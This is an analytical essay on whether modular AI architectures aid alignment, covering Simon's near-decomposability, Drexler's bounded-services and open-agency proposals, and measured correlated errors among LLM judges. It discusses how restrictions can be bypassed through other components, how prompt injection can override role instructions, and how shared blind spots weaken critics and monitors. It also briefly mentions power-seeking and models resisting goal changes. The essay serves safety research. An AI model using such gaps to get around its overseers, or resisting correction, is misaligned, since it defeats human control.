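# Modularity and decomposability of AI systems as aids to alignment

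## What modularity is and why it might make AI safer

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that people can examine, change or replace one at a time. Software engineers design for it, and biologists find it in cells and organs. In AI safety, the proposal is to build capable AI systems out of separable parts, because such systems should be easier to inspect, constrain and correct than a single system trained as a whole. Whether they are depends on what the parts are, and even more on what passes between them.

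A neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a result on to other neurons. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its output and changing the weights to reduce that error. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final output, and nothing in it favours a division of labour that a person could follow afterwards. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting, for instance by running code or sending requests to other programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio,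 Kankanhalli et al., 2026) treats this ability to act, with direct effects on the surroundings and on connected systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. An interface is the defined channel through which modules exchange information or requests. A monolithic system is one whose functions do not divide into parts that can be examined or replaced separately. Most real systems fall somewhere between modular and monolithic. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition of modularity. They attribute this to the many properties associated with the term, and observe that researchers typically rely on only one or two of them. Modules may be autonomous, specialised, reusable, combinable or replaceable. The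 distinction between these properties matters for safety because a part can be easy to replace and still be opaque, so evidence that a system has replaceable parts does not support a safety argument that depends on understanding them.

### Weak links between parts

The theory of why weak links help is older than modern AI. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the temperature is almost the same throughout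 the building.

It follows that in the short run each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way. For example, once the cubicles in each room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon also expressed the condition mathematically, using a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles in the same room listed next to each other. The large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound, ε. Choosing a smaller ε makes the condition stricter, so fewer systems qualify. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature.

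Modularity can reduce the number of interactions to check. If 100 parts may all affect one another, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check. If the same parts are sorted into ten modules of ten, there are 45 pairs within each module and 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 10 × 45 + 45 = 495, a tenth as many. If problems can also come from three parts acting at once, the reduction is larger, from 161,700 triples to 1,320.

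The other 4,500 pairs, made up of parts in different modules, still exist. The count leaves them out because it assumes that each pair of modules meets at a single interface and that checking this interface is enough. If parts can affect each other without going through the interface, all 4,950 pairs have to be checked.

The assumption can fail in two known ways, even in systems that look well divided. Simon noticed the first himself. In an economy, most industries have strong links to only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to loosen his definition. In an AI system, a shared memory or a coordinating program to which every other component reports would hold the same position. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, raises the second, which is that causal non-linearity, an idea absent from the 1962 paper, is a problem for near-decomposability.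 A small heat leak has a small effect, but where effects do not scale with causes, a weak link can have a very large one. For example, the single word "approved", passed from one program to another, carries very little data but may determine everything the system does next.

### Separate systems and separate parts of one network

Proposals for modular AI apply at two levels. At the system level, engineers join separate models or programs together. Eric Drexler has made two proposals of this type. In comprehensive AI services (2019), general intelligence belongs to a collection of bounded services. In open agency (2023), separate systems propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out under human direction. At the network level, the parts lie inside one neural network, and designers don't set the boundaries between them unless they make a special effort to. Evidence about one level is not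 evidence about the other. For example, showing that an email assistant can't access the payroll database doesn't show whether the model inside it has separable parts, and a model with clearly separate parts may still have unrestricted access to a company's servers.

A network can also divide one way by wiring and another way by function. It is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity by these connection patterns alone, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures it from the learned weights, with a score called the normalized cut, without using the data or the neurons' activity. A network is functionally modular if it divides into parts that each perform an identifiable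 job and can be altered separately. Functional modularity is a matter of degree. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a system shows some functional specialization if a function consistently uses only one of the system's sub-components, and might deserve to be called modular if the specialization is very pronounced. The strongest test comes from neuroscience and looks for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse.

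Dividing a network's wiring into modules does not guarantee that the modules will perform different functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this on toy networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the joint task ideally required them to share only one bit, about whether the digits were odd or even. One would therefore expect each module to specialize in its own digit. The study varied the number of connections between the modules and measured specialization in three ways, one of which was to disable a module and see how much performance fell. Networks that scored above 0.4 on the standard measure of structural modularity, which cannot exceed 0.5 in this set-up, still showed only weak specialization. A score of 0.4 corresponds to having about one in nine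 of the possible connections between modules, and specialization rose sharply only when almost all of these were absent. Because the networks were tiny and the task artificial, the results do not show how often divided structure fails to produce divided functions in large models.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where two functions are separable even though most neurons contribute to both. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on eleven small cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two tasks with no computation in common. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both tasks, and disabling selected neurons produced no dissociation, with a separation index of 0.00. They then searched for directions, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons, that served one task or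 the other. Disabling those directions gave an index of 0.37 when the search allowed only rotations, and 0.47 when it allowed a broader class of linear transformations. The method requires a researcher to name the two functions beforehand and supply examples of each, so it can only test for divisions that someone already suspects.

### Three safety claims and what each assumes

The case for modularity as a safety measure consists of three claims, and they need different things to be true.

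One reason modularity might make AI safer is that people can inspect the parts one at a time. Filan and colleagues write that analysts can study the function of individual modules and combine what they learn into an understanding of the whole. Simon illustrates how large the gain could be with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred.

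The argument depends on the click, a sign that one part is right whatever the others are doing. A program that sorts a list gives such a sign, since it passes or fails on its own. But a component that writes plans may look harmless alone and cause damage only when it works with another component that executes plans too literally. The inspection claim therefore assumes that a module behaves the same way in the full system as it does under test, which requires test inputs that resemble what the other modules will send. It also assumes that inspectors can read whatever crosses the interface. Simon also left open the possibility that complex systems without a layered structure largely escape human understanding, so the world may look tidy partly because people miss the rest of it. Similarly, someone who finds neat modules in an AI system may be missing the parts that are not modular.

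A separate claim is that people can restrict what each part learns about and what it can do. Béna and Goodman, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind, list "information encapsulation" among the properties of a functional module, meaning that it has restricted access to information outside its own state. The engineering counterpart is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its job requires. Bengio and colleagues place it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also recommend sandboxing, or confining an agent to a controlled environment so that its mistakes stay there. Restriction has a big advantage over inspection because it does not require anyone to understand the component.

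Restricting what a component can access works only if the declared interface is its only channel and no component on the other side supplies what the restriction withholds. Suppose a component without internet access can send text to one that has it. Unless the second component checks what it receives and sometimes refuses, the first can use the internet through it. An audit of either component's permissions would miss this because the access comes from the combination. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their ten principles is uneven, and they count multi-agent systems among the areas still being researched.

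The remaining claim is that people can replace a faulty part, or at least contain it. Sun and Guyon give the example of a workshop that buys raw material, forges parts from it and assembles them into a product. If the product fails because the material was bad, the workshop changes its purchasing and leaves its forging process unchanged. Simon illustrates the claim with two watchmakers whose watches each have about a thousand pieces. The first builds each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. The second builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption at each piece, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch.

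Replacing a faulty module takes more than a clean boundary, however. Somebody has to notice the fault and trace it to the right module. The other modules must not depend on the faulty module's quirks. End-to-end training tends to create this dependence because it adjusts every module to suit the others' current behavior. The replacement must also not have the same defect as the original. This is a danger when both are language models with similar training data, because such models are liable to correlated error, a mistake that several components make together because they share data, weights or methods.

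Containment has a time limit. The rooms in Simon's building are nearly independent for hours, but after some days they are all equally warm. A boundary that only slows the spread of a fault is useful if somebody acts in the meantime. If nobody is watching, or if the components exchange thousands of messages before anyone looks, the fault may soon reach the whole system.

A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others. The sandboxed opaque model is restricted but not inspectable. Researchers can study and disable the overlapping functions that Saha and colleagues separated, but those functions run through the same neurons, so there is no boundary between them to enforce.

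### Why a role does not limit capability

Suppose a developer builds an AI organization, meaning several language-model agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. One agent plans, another writes code and a third reviews the code. The three agents may be copies of one model, each with a different instruction at the start of its input, even though a diagram of the system would show them as separate boxes. In that case, each agent could do the others' jobs, because they all have the same weights.

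Sun and Guyon distinguish task modularity, which divides an objective into smaller objectives, from model modularity, which divides the system that meets the objective. Assigning roles provides only task modularity and leaves the model as capable as it was. Instructing a component to check spelling changes what it usually does, which is often useful, but other instructions can override that one. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads. If a spelling checker follows such a command, the attacker can use all the abilities of the underlying model.

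The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and notes that developers often adapt them to particular domains. If a developer uses such a model for every role in a modular system, every module has this broad range of abilities.

The comparison with a human office is misleading. In an office, roles and abilities go together, since the accountant mostly cannot do the surgeon's job. Human limits also keep the links between people sparse. Simon pointed out that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, which restricts how many others can take part in most of what that person does. Copies of a program have no such limit unless somebody imposes one, so the designers of an AI organization must build and then protect the weak links that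 a human organization has naturally.

Giving a component a narrow task does not limit what it is able to do. Taking away its tools, data or running time limits the harm it can do directly but leaves its skills intact. To limit the skills themselves, a developer can build the component from a model that never had them. A small network trained only to separate spam from ordinary mail will not make plans, whatever instructions it receives. If a system built from such parts is to have general capability, that capability has to come from how the parts are combined.

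## Building general capability from bounded AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed comprehensive AI services at a time when most writing about the risks of advanced AI described a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such an agent could learn more or less any task and would rewrite itself until it far surpassed the people who built it. Drexler thought this picture was based too closely on human minds, which combine learning, acting and improving, whereas software can keep them separate.

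The unit of his model is the service, a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. General intelligence then means being able to keep developing new services, so a collection of systems can have it.

### What makes a task bounded

A bounded task limits the result a system has to deliver, the resources it can use and the time it can take. Translation is the example Drexler relies on most. The system receives a text, and its task ends when it returns the translation. Nothing that happens next year affects its score, so planning for next year would not improve that score.

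Translation is a narrow task, but it can require broad knowledge. A good translator has to know some chemistry and history, the rules of several sports, and a lot about why people do things. He expected developers to want all of this in a translation system. He cited a Google system that handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters (adjustable weights), no more than the version for a single pair. The system encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever language they came from. It had learned something about meaning that was not specific to any one language, and it used this only to translate.

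The training examples, the measure of error and the limits on computing power define the task of translation, so nobody has to define translation itself. For tasks of this kind, this resolves the old worry that people can't state a goal precisely enough for a powerful system to pursue it safely.

Drexler argued that stronger optimization, meaning a more thorough search for whatever scores best, makes systems for bounded tasks less dangerous, not more as many people assumed, because it removes abilities the task doesn't need. Suppose developers choose the translation system that maximizes Q − λC, where Q is the quality of the output, C is the computing it uses and λ is the weight they give to computing. An ability to plan vehicle routes would add to C without improving Q, so it would lower the score, and more thorough optimization would leave less of it. Developers can also set λ well above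 the actual cost of computing, because its purpose is to shape the system. Drexler compared such specialized systems to a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers.

This works only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes resource use and side effects. Without those conditions, the same optimization becomes a hazard. His example is a system with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

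### How a service that builds services covers new tasks

Services can handle a wider range of tasks by calling on other services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, needs components for vision, route planning, speech recognition and working out what the passengers mean. Developers can connect these components in advance, but a large and changing collection of services needs a way to match each new task to a service that can do it.

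Drexler pictured a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. He thought engineers might be able to build such a space. One network would turn a description of the task into a vector t, a long list of numbers, and another would turn each service into a vector s in the same space. The system would then send the task to the service with the highest cosine similarity, t·s / (|t||s|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Scale did not seem to be an obstacle, since one search method could already find the hundred nearest of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba used it to match customers with products.

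Some tasks will not be covered by any existing service. Suppose a museum wants a system that dates pottery from photographs. The request goes to a service that develops other services, which covers a much wider range of tasks but works much more slowly. It works out what the museum wants, asks about anything unclear and suggests a design. It then gathers examples, trains a candidate, tests it and hands it over. Other services monitor the result and collect complaints for the next version. The first customer waits and pays for the development, and afterwards dating pottery is an ordinary service. If the development service fails too, a broader and slower layer of AI research systems looks for new network designs and training methods.

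Most of the model's generality comes from this development service. Drexler maintained that its work is also bounded, because each job is to build a given system with given computing power in an acceptable time. Each job is bounded in this way, but the range of jobs has no limit, and some clients will ask for something dangerous. Drexler acknowledged that a service that can build anything can build a self-modifying agent with goals of its own. Limiting the task of building a system does not limit what the finished system can do, so somebody has to decide which requests the service should refuse.

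### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Arguments for runaway AI improvement usually describe a single machine that improves itself. Drexler argues that the improvement doesn't require such a machine. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research, and each advance speeds up the next. Designing chips, writing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs are loosely connected tasks, and none of them requires competence at everything.

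He relied here on a distinction between learning and competence. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve problems brilliantly. People rarely have one without the other, but software developers routinely separate the two. They can release a version that never changes and train its successor somewhere else.

Self-driving cars show the advantages of training a system centrally. A thousand cars collect driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car. The manufacturer pools the records, trains a new version and tests it before any car receives it. A car that learned alone would improve more slowly. It would also be harder to check, because its behavior might change after testing. This problem is worst for an agent that continually rewrites itself.

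All of this is compatible with rapid progress. He expected research of this kind to accelerate, possibly very fast, and warned that ordinary risks such as misuse and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people thought.

This part has held up fairly well. By 2023 he could point to language models that generated training data for other language models, without any of them modifying itself. But development systems are now less separate from the applications they produce than he imagined. He saw no reason for a translation system to include the tools for developing AI, whereas the general model that a company sells today may also help prepare the data and code for its successor. Developers can still keep each version fixed while they test it, but a fault in one version may carry over into the next.

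### Engineering design as a harder case

Engineering design is a much harder case than translation, because a good design system has to model the physical world, make plans and explain them to people. Drexler chose this example because an AI system uses the same abilities in the standard story where it recruits people as unwitting tools.

If a town wanted a footbridge, one component in his scheme would talk with the client and turn words and sketches into a rough concept. Another would turn the concept into formal specifications such as load, span and cost. The core of the system would then repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, while a shared library kept earlier designs for reuse. People would compare the designs that passed screening and decide what to build. No component would have the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of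 the world.

An undivided agent would have to do all the same work out of sight, whereas a system divided into services produces a written specification that an engineer can read and scores that she can question. Involving the client helps the process, since its main purpose is to find out what the client wants.

The scheme is safer than asking one opaque agent to "build a bridge", but its safety depends heavily on the simulator. A thorough search will find designs that score well because the simulator is wrong about them, so somebody needs to check the designs without relying on it. He also conceded that systems which give people what they think they want can do enormous harm, especially when developers compete for customers. Advice is the clearest case. A developer can optimize it for the results it would produce if the client accepted it, which gives the system no reason to manipulate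 the client. But if sales depend on how appealing the advice is, competition may still favor manipulative advice.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler's model combines a forecast with a recommendation, and the two are easy to confuse. He predicted that AI would develop as a growing set of task-focused services, as it seemed to be doing in 2019, and recommended that developers keep to this pattern because it is safer. He considered it fortunate that the forecast and the recommendation matched, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they are already doing.

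If the forecast is right and industry builds bounded services because they are cheaper and better, the safety benefits require almost no sacrifice. If something else proves cheaper and better, the recommendation to build bounded services may still be right, but someone will have to accept higher costs and worse performance to follow it. Developments in AI since 2019 can therefore count against the forecast without showing that bounded services are unsafe.

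The forecast also allowed for AGI agents. He thought they would probably appear unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to build one and advanced services would make it easier. He denied only that there was a compelling practical reason to do so.

### Why off-task abilities did not stay absent

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out. GPT-2 was an early step towards foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. Drexler had expected separate systems to provide most services. Four years later, he acknowledged that a single technology was providing translation, summaries, conversation, medical answers and computer code.

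That weakens one of his more specific claims. He wrote in 2019 that competencies far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system. This was true of the systems he was describing, but it is false of a translation service that runs on a foundation model, because the same model can write software or explain a proof when prompted. In his 2023 summary of the argument, he claims only that people can often infer the scope of a system's competence within bounds.

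The premise that training tends to remove abilities that use computing without helping with the task was sound, but the argument failed because the training task changed. A model trained to predict text of every kind has hardly any off-task abilities to lose, because chemistry, law and programming all help it predict some of the text.

The translation example already shows the difficulty. If knowing chemistry makes a system better at translating chemistry books, then optimizing for translation will preserve its knowledge of chemistry. Drexler noticed that the best division of expertise among modules would be soft, and that developers would choose it for efficiency rather than to restrict any part. He relied on the form of the task to restrict the system, and described translation as a function from text strings to text strings. But a chatbot is also a function from text to text, and so is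 a program that writes plans for other programs to carry out. Training, rather than the form of the task, kept the 2019 systems to translation.

A related principle still holds. A system's output cannot contain information that is missing from everything the system receives, in training and in use. For example, nobody could infer an encyclopedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. But the principle now rules out little, because foundation models learn from a large share of what people have written.

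### Why one model came to fill many roles

In 2019, Drexler questioned whether training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage. At the time, learning one video game often did little to help a system learn the next, and he regarded generality as a challenge rather than a default.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting who still accepts much of the model, answers with an argument about cost. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, firms will work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model instead costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion rather than $100 trillion. These prices are invented, but the argument depends only on most of the cost being shared across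 tasks.

If Barnett is right, automation may arrive all at once after a long wait, instead of spreading from task to task. Few firms will be able to pay for the general model, so a great many services will depend on a handful of suppliers. Those services will also be built on the same model, so a defect in it can appear in all of them. Barnett sees a possible benefit in having few suppliers, since they are easier to control than thousands. However, somebody has to use that control for it to help, whereas the services inherit the model's defects automatically.

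His revision leaves room for specialization, but moves it to a later stage. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that translates millions of documents has good reason to compress the model until it does little besides translate. At that stage, the price on computing, λ, does favor specialization. The company would have to test how much of the original's other abilities the compressed model retains.

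### Do general agents refute the model?

The agents that companies sold in 2025 and 2026 typically use one general model to read web pages, write and run code, operate other software and draft documents. Customers evidently value them. Does that refute the claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value?

Drexler was writing about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and he counted stable, task-focused agents among the services. Commercial agents mostly work on what a user has asked for, and the underlying model does not retrain itself while it works, so their sales are little evidence of the value of self-modification or open-ended goals.

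His reasons for the claim have held up less well. He thought that putting broad competence into one system would be difficult and would bring little benefit over a well-coordinated set of services. It turned out to be easier than he expected, and it has an obvious benefit, because a customer with a loosely defined job does not have to work out beforehand which services the job will need. Looking back in 2023, he granted that language models might make general agents more directly accessible than people had thought, and that they "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that such agents must be more complex than services.

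Some of the disagreement is about words. By Drexler's definition, the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means the same as the "general" in AGI, and a useful agent counts as a service. If every product is a service, no product could be evidence against the forecast. The forecast can be tested only if it claims that general capability will come from coordinating narrower systems. Foundation models are evidence against that claim, since a single network has a great deal of general capability. Products fit it better, because they usually combine the network with search engines, databases and ordinary programs. The forecast was about half right, but it was wrong that the components would be narrow, which would have limited what each one could do.

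The argument about value has another gap. It compares what agents and services could do for a customer, but some people have other motives. A government or company that believed an autonomous agent would give it a decisive lead might build one quickly, before anyone had prepared a defence, even if services could eventually match everything the agent did. Drexler hoped that the world would have powerful defensive services in place before such agents appeared. If connecting a few existing services is enough to make an agent, agents may appear soon after the services do.

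### What remains when one model fills many roles

A task can still be bounded when a foundation model performs it. A company can send the model one document, ask for a translation, provide no tools, keep no record of the exchange and stop the process after a minute. The job is then about as bounded as it was in 2019. But limits on what enters and leaves a component now have to provide the bounds that missing abilities were supposed to provide, and whoever runs the deployment can remove those limits in an afternoon.

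Separating development from use also remains valuable, because people can test a fixed version, though a foundation model needs more testing than a narrow system. Testers of a system that can only translate mainly look for bad translations, but if the translator is a foundation model, they also have to try prompt injection on it.

Independence among services has held up less well. Drexler expected developers to naturally produce diverse systems that compete with and criticize one another. Four years later, he still thought that training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and prompting could make models diverse. Prompting is the weakest of the three because copies of one model can still make correlated errors.

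Drexler still recommends task-focused systems. In 2023 he wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value or safety of powerful unitary agents, and that developing them seemed riskier and more difficult than developing equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones. Developers now have to choose deliberately to follow this advice, and it is easiest to follow for the components where it matters least. A company can save money by replacing a general model with a small translator. It has much less reason to use a narrow model for the component that interprets what people want, makes plans and assigns work to the others, because there it is paying for breadth. Barnett gives the example of a chief executive, a role in which he thinks even more than human generality might be worth the expense. Drexler likewise expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions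 and coordinate other models, until they worked much like general agents.

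## Giving planning, review and action to separate AI systems

If the component that interprets people's wishes and makes plans has to be a general model, a developer can still limit what it decides. In Drexler's open agency model (2023), some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the steps, while people choose among the options. Drexler contrasted this with a unitary agent, a single opaque system that forms its own plans and acts on them, possibly without anyone seeing the plan first.

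Drexler started from how people already use generative models, which produce text, images or designs in response to a prompt. A designer can ask for ten pictures and throw nine away, and he proposed treating plans the same way. A plan that nobody selects has no effect on the world, so a model that sometimes produces terrible plans is tolerable as long as somebody recognizes them.

Open agency is a role architecture, meaning it specifies the roles and how they relate, but not which systems fill them. Drexler warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He recommended the approach for jobs that need many skills over a long period. For board games and driving, where decisions come quickly, he thought a single agent might be efficient and unproblematic.

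### Building a factory

One of Drexler's examples of a suitable job is building a factory. Suppose a manager at a company prompts a planning model to design a factory that makes 100,000 heat pumps a year, opens within three years on a budget of £80 million, and discharges nothing into the river. She attaches drawings of the company's existing factory, since Drexler expected such prompts to include precedents and rough sketches as well as goals and budgets.

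Several generative models then together produce forty plans, with different sites, layouts and suppliers. Separate critics compare the plans. One estimates costs, another checks floor loads and fire exits, a third predicts the effects on the river, and a fourth only looks for reasons to reject each plan. The critics reduce the forty plans to four and attach their objections, and the managers choose one.

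Agents with limited tasks carry out the plan. One buys the steel, with a spending limit and a delivery date, and its authority ends when the steel arrives. Another books contractors for the foundations. Neither can change the plan. Monitors compare the work with the plan. If the first excavations show that the ground is softer than the survey predicted, the monitors report it and the foundation work stops. The planning models receive a new prompt that includes the soil data, and the critics review the revised plans as they did the originals. The company loses a few weeks but avoids pouring concrete for a building that would sink.

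A real project would also involve thousands of small decisions that no plan covers. If the steel supplier goes bankrupt, for example, the buying agent could refer the problem back to the planners, which is slow, or find another supplier itself. The more it improvises, the more planning it does without a critic's review. The company has to decide how much improvising to allow, and pressure to finish on time will push it to allow more.

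### What the division changes

Drexler claimed that open agency changes several standard problems in AI safety. One is corrigibility, or how readily a system lets people correct it or change its goals. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist a new one, because the old goal would then go unmet. In an open agency, the goal is part of a prompt. If the company decides to make air conditioners instead of heat pumps, it writes a different prompt, and the planning models have no reason to resist the change.

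This description fit language models better in early 2023 than it does now. Drexler saw them as systems that generate text without seeking goals, though he noted that they readily simulate characters who do seek goals, including some that had threatened people they perceived as enemies. Developers have since trained models extensively to complete long tasks, which could give them tendencies that a new prompt does not remove. Developers would now have to test each planning model to find out whether it has a stake in its earlier plans.

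He also expected open agency to help with interpretability, which is how well people can understand what a system is doing and why. Planners must express plans in a form other components can act on, so people can often read them too. Critics can also reject poorly explained plans. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that sensible developers would make a unitary agent write out its plans as well, and that a written plan is not enough without interpretability research on the system that produced it.

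Drexler's approach still has some advantage over a unitary agent. A unitary agent can write one plan and follow another, whereas the agents that build the factory receive only the plan that the managers approved. But the reader was right that a written plan is not enough, because a proposal to build beside a particular electricity substation may be clear in every detail without showing why the model preferred that site.

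The remaining problem is power-seeking. An agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, since these help with almost any goal. An agent given a task with a deadline and a budget has much less reason to do so. However, these limits apply to one task at a time, and a hundred modest purchases could add up to something that nobody approved, so somebody has to check the total. The limits also don't prevent a person who wants power from setting goals that serve that aim. Drexler accepted that dangerous agents would still appear, some of them under human direction, and that preventing a catastrophe might require human coordination that is hard to achieve.

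He claimed only that separate roles and small steps make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic. This approach depends heavily on the critics catching mistakes.

### How much three reviewers are worth

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This calculation is the usual reason for adding reviewers, and it makes even a group of mediocre ones look very valuable.

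Now suppose that 5% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all three share. If *c* is the chance of a shared blind spot, *m* is each reviewer's chance of missing any other flaw and *n* is the number of reviewers, the chance that all of them miss a flaw is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

That is about fifty times the original figure. Hiring seven more reviewers with the same blind spot would only reduce the new figure to 5.0%, as would training the original three until they miss just 1% of the other flaws.

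This calculation adds the blind spot to the original 10%, so each reviewer misses slightly more flaws than before, but this hardly affects the result. If each reviewer still misses 10% of flaws in total, and half of those misses come from the shared blind spot, all three miss a flaw 5.0% of the time. If the three are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the second and third reviewers catch no additional flaws.

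Drexler was aware of this and asked for "diverse, independent" evaluation. It is unclear whether developers can get such evaluation from existing models.

### Measuring correlated error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities.

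The same study found that shared errors weaken review even when there is only one reviewer, because a model judging another's answers accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or model family. So a critic in an open agency needs to be independent of the planner as well as of the other critics.

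Three studies measured the value of using a panel of models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked small open-weight models and leading commercial ones which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models with various prompts to check labels for online commerce.

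All three used the same formula. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, *n* judges provide about as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0, the effective number equals the actual number. When ρ is 1, it is one, however large the panel.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
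| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so judges as correlated as Kohli's could never provide more than about 2.6. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. A company that approves factory plans because nine models found nothing wrong with them should expect some of those plans to have faults the models missed.

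The three commercial models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right more than 90% of the time, much more often than the small models. They also shared far more of their errors, making the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Language models also share errors when forecasting, which is relevant because a critic has to predict whether a plan will work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

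Some of this correlation may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item. This matters most for accurate models, which have few other errors. For example, if a judge is marked wrong on 8% of items and 3% of the official answers are mistaken, over a third of its recorded errors could come from the answer key. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the official answers made little difference to the correlation among their small models, but those models make so many mistakes that the result is weak evidence about the commercial ones. None of these studies asked models to find flaws in a long plan, so their figures should not be used directly in the calculation for three reviewers, although they do make a value of *c* near zero implausible.

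### Getting reviewers that differ

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Among the leading commercial models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same between Google's Gemini models (0.40) as between models from different companies (0.42).

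Mixing strong and weak models increased the judges' independence much more. The correlation between a commercial model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six commercial ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best commercial models alone scored 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the commercial models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel did best. Weak reviewers differ from strong ones partly because they make mistakes that strong ones do not, so their independence helps only if somebody can tell their good objections from their bad ones.

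Critics in an open agency do not have to vote, though, so a single critic that notices the weak floor can tell the managers even if nine others approve the plan. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) seems to show how much this could help. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%.

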